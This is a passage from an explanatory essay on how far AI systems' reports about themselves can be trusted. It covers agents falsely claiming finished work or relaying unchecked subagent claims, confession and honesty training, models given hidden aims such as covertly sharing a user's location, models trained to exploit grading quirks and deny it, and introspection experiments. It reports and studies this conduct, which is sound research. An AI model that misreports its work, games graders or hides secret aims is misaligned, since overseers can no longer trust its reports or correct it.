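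A similar format worked less well after an agent had broken a rule. In one of Fayyazi and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of candid reports by Muse Glimmer from 19% to 45%, but did not clearly reduce false ones. In another, it increased how often gpt-oss claimed to have complied, from 16% of cases to 42%. The evidence an agent lists is also part of its self-report, so the user still has to check it against the log.

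### Why agents overclaim

One likely cause is training that rewards agents for appearing to finish. Developers train agents partly by scoring their work, and a grader who sees only the final report can't tell finished work from a convincing description of it. For example, an honest report of partial work might earn half marks, while a false claim of completion earns full marks if the grader doesn't check the log and zero if it does. Overclaiming would then score better on average if the grader checks less than half the time. A grader easily persuaded by confident language, like the AI judges Advani tested, would make this worse.

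According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims that its earlier model o3 made about its own actions. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody tested the same models without the training, so it may still have helped.

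Agents could also learn to overclaim without being rewarded for a false report. If they finish every task during training, doing the work and saying it is done always go together, so training never teaches them to separate the two. To fix this, developers would need to include training tasks that agents sometimes fail to finish, since checking logs more often would not help. Smyth and colleagues suggest both explanations but did not test either.

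Lost context can produce a sincere false report, such as when an agent's software shortens a long session and drops the line that recorded a failed test. Tang and colleagues identified lost context as a cause in 4.3% of all their episodes. The true share among inaccurate self-reports could be higher, because they couldn't determine the cause of nearly half of those. Lost context is unlikely to explain all overclaims. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, every model had enough room in its context for all the files, though an agent could still have lost track of which ones it had opened.

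An agent may also pass on a false claim from another agent. Many agents hand parts of a task to subagents and may know only what the subagents report back. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

To see how delegation affects reports, Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models, either requiring or forbidding them to use subagents. Agents that delegated were more likely to read every file. But when a review was still incomplete, delegation made the Claude models more likely to mislead the user, while the GPT models misled the user almost every time whether or not they delegated. A programmer checking the work of an agent that delegates therefore needs the subagents' logs as well as the main agent's.

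## Training and testing AI systems to report on themselves

A log can show which commands an AI system gave, but not what it was trying to do, why it gave one answer instead of another, what it knew at the time, or whether it feels anything. The obvious way to find out is to ask the system, and researchers have looked for ways to make its answers more reliable.

### Why a model's word is weak evidence

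A language model first learns to predict human text, in which people often describe their aims, reasons and feelings. Its developer then trains it to give answers that graders approve of. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) warns that this can reward a model for merely appearing to share its developers' aims. If the model says it has no hidden goals, it may have none, or it may have learned that graders like this answer. If models with hidden goals say this as often as models without them, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives an observer no evidence either way. A model's claim to be plotting something may be equally uninformative, because human text includes many stories about scheming machines.

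Even a true self-report may not come from self-examination. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned to say so in training. Models also explain their own conduct badly. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints only 25% of the time when they had influenced its answers.

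A model can report reliably on itself only if it has some access to the fact in question and is disposed to disclose it. Honesty training is meant to strengthen that disposition, and introspection experiments test whether the model has access.

### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training a model to admit when it has broken its instructions. It works like this:

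1. The model answers a request as usual.
2. A system message then asks it for a confession, which is a separate report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, and says whether it followed each. It also mentions anything it was unsure about.
4. During training, the answer earns a reward for being correct, helpful, safe and so on.
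5. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this never affects the reward for the answer.

This is more generous than the leniency regulators offer, because the model loses nothing by confessing and earns a reward if the confession is honest.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. These labels could fool a grader that didn't count the words. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

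The grader often can't check what happened. If it could, the developer could simply penalise the bad answer. OpenAI relies on the assumption that giving a true account with evidence will usually be easier for a model than inventing a false one that convinces the grader.

To test this, OpenAI used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to trick the grader with its answers, so its scores rose while its true accuracy fell. Its confessions, though, became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. But the researchers didn't repeat the training without confessions, so it isn't clear how much of this improvement came from rewarding the confessions.

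OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model misbehaved and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehaviour that it didn't confess was higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those where the model behaved well.

Suppose the model misbehaves without confessing in 44 of 1,000 cases. The table shows how much the way we should interpret those 44 cases depends on how often the model misbehaves overall, assuming it never confesses to something it didn't do.

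| Cases with misbehaviour | Share of misbehaviour it doesn't confess | Chance that it misbehaved, before asking | Chance that it misbehaved, if it doesn't confess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.8% | 50% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 44% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 50 | 88% | 5% | 4.4% |

In the first row, the absence of a confession is very reassuring. In the last row, the model hides almost all of its misbehaviour, so an observer can learn almost nothing from its silence, yet the headline figure is the same. A developer wanting to show that confessions work should therefore publish the share of misbehaviour that its model admits.

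OpenAI says almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous. That is good news about this model, but it also means the tests may not have given it much reason to lie in its confessions.

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher whose group also studies honesty training, objects that the training probably made the model's confessions more thorough, not more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before the training, and when OpenAI's researchers checked its earlier mistakes, they found none in which it had intentionally left something out. The researchers accept that Marks may be right, but don't rule out an improvement in honesty as well.

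OpenAI's researchers and Marks also disagree about the weak-grader experiment. The researchers expect that the model would have confessed much less without the reward for honesty, whereas Marks doesn't expect that its confession rate would have fallen. Repeating the experiment without that reward would help settle this. Marks also wants a test in which the untrained model lies in its confessions, because only such a test could show that training removes the lies.

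### Training models that have something to hide

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested models that had a reason to lie. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model gave a false answer in half of the exchanges, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was right.

Next, they gave the model long tasks with a secret aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more, or sharing the user's location with an outside email address. They told it to keep the aim confidential, and afterwards asked whether it had a secret aim.

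The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret aim. The trained version had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means that a model admits every secret aim and makes no false confessions. It falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. These figures imply that it denied about 4% of its real secret aims. A denial was therefore about 25 times as likely when the model had no secret aim as when it had one. Before the training, a denial was equally likely in both cases.

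When questioned further, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its aim, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. On three of the four tasks, giving the trained model an innocent cover story did not change how much it revealed.

This result is striking because the training never mentioned secret aims, but the model may have confessed partly because it had become less obedient to system instructions. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's, the original model followed the system instruction 72% of the time and the trained one 61%. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause. They also wrote the secret aims into the model's instructions, where it could read them. A model that picked up an aim during training might be unable to describe it.

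The training made the model more candid, but the model carried out its secret aims about as often as before. It also reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded.

Most of the effect disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model only to admit false answers that they had written for it. Marks argues that this happened because the original model already admitted such errors, so the training had no dishonesty to correct. He concludes that honesty training carries over to new situations only if it corrects lies the model would otherwise tell.

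A study by Rowan Wang and others in Marks's group also supports this. They trained models to report honestly on one set of topics and tested them on others, including some on which they had trained the models to lie. Average honesty across five test settings rose from 27% to 52%, which is a large improvement, but an observer still couldn't rely on a model that is honest about half the time.

Wang's team also tried to create a separate channel for honest statements by having models write inside special tags. None of their attempts worked better than training the model to be more honest in its ordinary answers and then asking it to use the tags. The models told the same lies inside the tags as outside them. Marks still thinks a separate channel could work, because models often reveal things in their written reasoning that they hide in their answers.

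Dietz and colleagues separated honest reporting from the model's ordinary behavior more completely. They trained a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model answers, then switch on to review the answer. Developers can therefore train these weights to flag problems as readily as they like without changing how the model behaves.

They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks in how its answers were graded, such as a preference for mentioning countries' populations. It had also been trained to deny doing so.

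| Who reviewed the answers | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the extra weights | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama had never learned the quirks, so it could judge only by the text. The reviewer with the extra weights often explained the invented quirks in its reviews, so it evidently used what the model had learned.

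Even so, most of its flags would be wrong if exploitation were rare. If 1 answer in 100 exploited a quirk, only about 17% of the flags would be correct. A developer could use the flags to choose which answers to investigate, but not to prove exploitation.

The most accurate version of the reviewer, which was right 96% of the time, reread the conversation with the extra weights on, which slightly changed the model's internal state. Versions that worked from the original state were right 85% to 87% of the time. The reviewer's advantage may therefore come mostly from sharing the model's training, and less from having access to its internal state as it answered.

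It was also very bad at spotting made-up statistics unless Dietz and colleagues trained it to do so. They suggest that a model may invent a number without detecting that the number is false. If so, even an honest model couldn't report the invention.

### Testing whether models can observe themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can report facts about themselves that others can't learn from watching them. They asked models to predict something about how they would answer a question, such as whether the answer would be an odd or even number, then asked the question and compared the answer with the prediction.

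Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own answers from 32.6% to 49.4%. More tellingly, Llama 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, even though GPT-4o is generally the stronger model and had trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed too. But models did poorly at predicting properties of long answers, such as stories.

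Llama's advantage has other possible explanations. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may predict another badly because their training data or built-in tendencies differ. Binder and colleagues themselves suggest that a model may predict its answer by working it out internally. Such predictions would help an observer who wants to know what the model will do, but they wouldn't show that the model can observe its own aims.

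Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, used a more direct test. He created the internal state himself, so he knew what a correct report would be. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it read a request about a word such as "bread". He then subtracted its average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represents bread. Finally, he added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

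With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected thought about 20% of the time. It did so before writing the word, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything.

A correct report was therefore strong evidence of an injected thought. The lack of such a report was very weak evidence that no thought had been injected, with a likelihood ratio of 1.25 (100% divided by 80%). Lindsey tested models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may do better.

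He also tested what models report about their own intentions. When he forced an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's answer and asked about it, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for that word into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to say that it had meant to write it. Its report depended on its internal state, which is better than guessing from the text alone, but the report was wrong because Lindsey had inserted both the word and the apparent intention.

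Other researchers repeated the injection test on models whose weights are public. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) focuses mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, and Lederman and Mahowald used large Qwen and Llama models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). The table shows how often models claimed to detect a thought.

| Model | When there was one | When there was none |
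|---|---|---|
| Gemma before it was trained as an assistant | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Gemma as released | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 235B with the best injection point | 53.9% | 0 of 30 trials |

Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, its claims to have detected an injection were uninformative, because it made them just as often when there was nothing to detect. The released model made no false claims but missed most injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that training a model to deny having thoughts also suppresses its accurate reports, which would explain why detection rose so much once the researchers removed Gemma's tendency to refuse.

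Models are better at detecting that something is odd than at identifying what it is. When Qwen misidentified the thought Lederman and Mahowald had injected, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time, regardless of what the thought was. An observer could therefore have good reason to believe a model's report that something unusual had happened, but little reason to believe its description.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models specifically detect the injection. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When given the choice between reporting a manipulated prompt and an injected thought, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart. They may detect only that something is unusual,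 without distinguishing whether it comes from the prompt or an injection.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence they had changed. The finished model was right 89.6% of the time. But a simple statistical classifier reading the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time, and it did better than chance even on an untrained model. Finding the altered sentence is therefore easy, and success at it doesn't show that a model could explain its reasoning or report its goals. When the researchers made the change at a slightly later stage of processing, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

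### Claims about feelings and consciousness

Researchers can check a model's report of an injected thought because they know what they injected. They have no agreed way of creating or measuring an experience in a model, so they can't find out how often a model would report one correctly or falsely.

Some claims of experience are clearly unreliable. Lederman and Mahowald found that, with one setting, injections led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. In Lindsey's tests, Claude sometimes described emotional reactions to an injected thought. He says his experiments can't show whether these descriptions reflect anything real and don't address whether AI systems have subjective experience.

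If a developer trains a model to say that it has feelings, or that it has none, the model will say so whether or not that is true, so its answer is uninformative. The Gemma results make this a practical concern, because training a model to deny feelings may also suppress reports that would have been accurate.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) separate introspection from consciousness. They accept a model's correct inference of its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, as a minimal case of introspection, though they presume it involved no conscious experience. They don't accept a model's account of how it had written a creative piece as introspection.

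Binder and colleagues hope that models with better introspection could one day help people judge whether those models are suffering. To make that plausible, researchers would first need to show that a model accurately reports many kinds of known internal state without having been trained on what to say about them. Even then, they would have to assume that its accuracy extends to experiences, an assumption they couldn't check. For now, a model's statement that it does or doesn't suffer should hardly change an observer's opinion, which has to rest on other evidence, such as how the system works.

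### How AI systems differ from human reporting parties

AI researchers can give one copy of a model a hidden aim, leave another copy alone and ask both the same questions. They can then measure how often a model confesses and how often it does so falsely. Regulators and mediators usually have to guess these rates, since a regulator, for example, can't build a factory with a known secret to see whether its manager would confess. However, rates measured this way may not apply to an aim that nobody planted.

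Researchers can also question a model repeatedly from the same starting point, without it remembering earlier attempts. Li and colleagues asked each set of questions ten times and counted only the details that appeared in at least half of the attempts. This removes random errors, but the ten answers are not independent evidence. If training has taught a model to deny something, it may deny it every time, as the original GPT-4.1 did.

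Li and colleagues also had a separate copy of the model, trained to be honest and with access to the same notes, answer questions about what the original had done. Investigators can't do this with a human suspect. The copy was only slightly worse at detecting secret aims than a model reporting on its own work, though cover stories misled it more easily.

Singh and colleagues point out that a model's internal computations are fully observable, whereas psychologists have to infer much of what happens in a person's mind from behaviour. Early in one model's training, Rubin's classifier found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Researchers may therefore sometimes learn more by examining a model than by asking it. But the classifier learned from hundreds of examples with known answers, and nobody has such examples for a goal that no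 one knows about.

Other differences make AI systems' self-reports harder to believe. Fining a factory for a false report doesn't change how its emissions sensor works, but penalising a model for a false report in training changes both its behaviour and how it describes that behaviour. The model may become more honest, or it may learn which lies the grader misses. Using confessions to decide which answers to penalise would also give the model an incentive to stop confessing.

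People and firms often tell the truth because they expect to need others' trust later. Many AI models remember nothing between conversations, and their developers may replace them within months, so a model may have no lasting reputation to lose. An earlier version's honesty is also weak evidence about its successor. The developer does have a reputation, and unlike the model, it can be fined or sued if it vouches for false reports.
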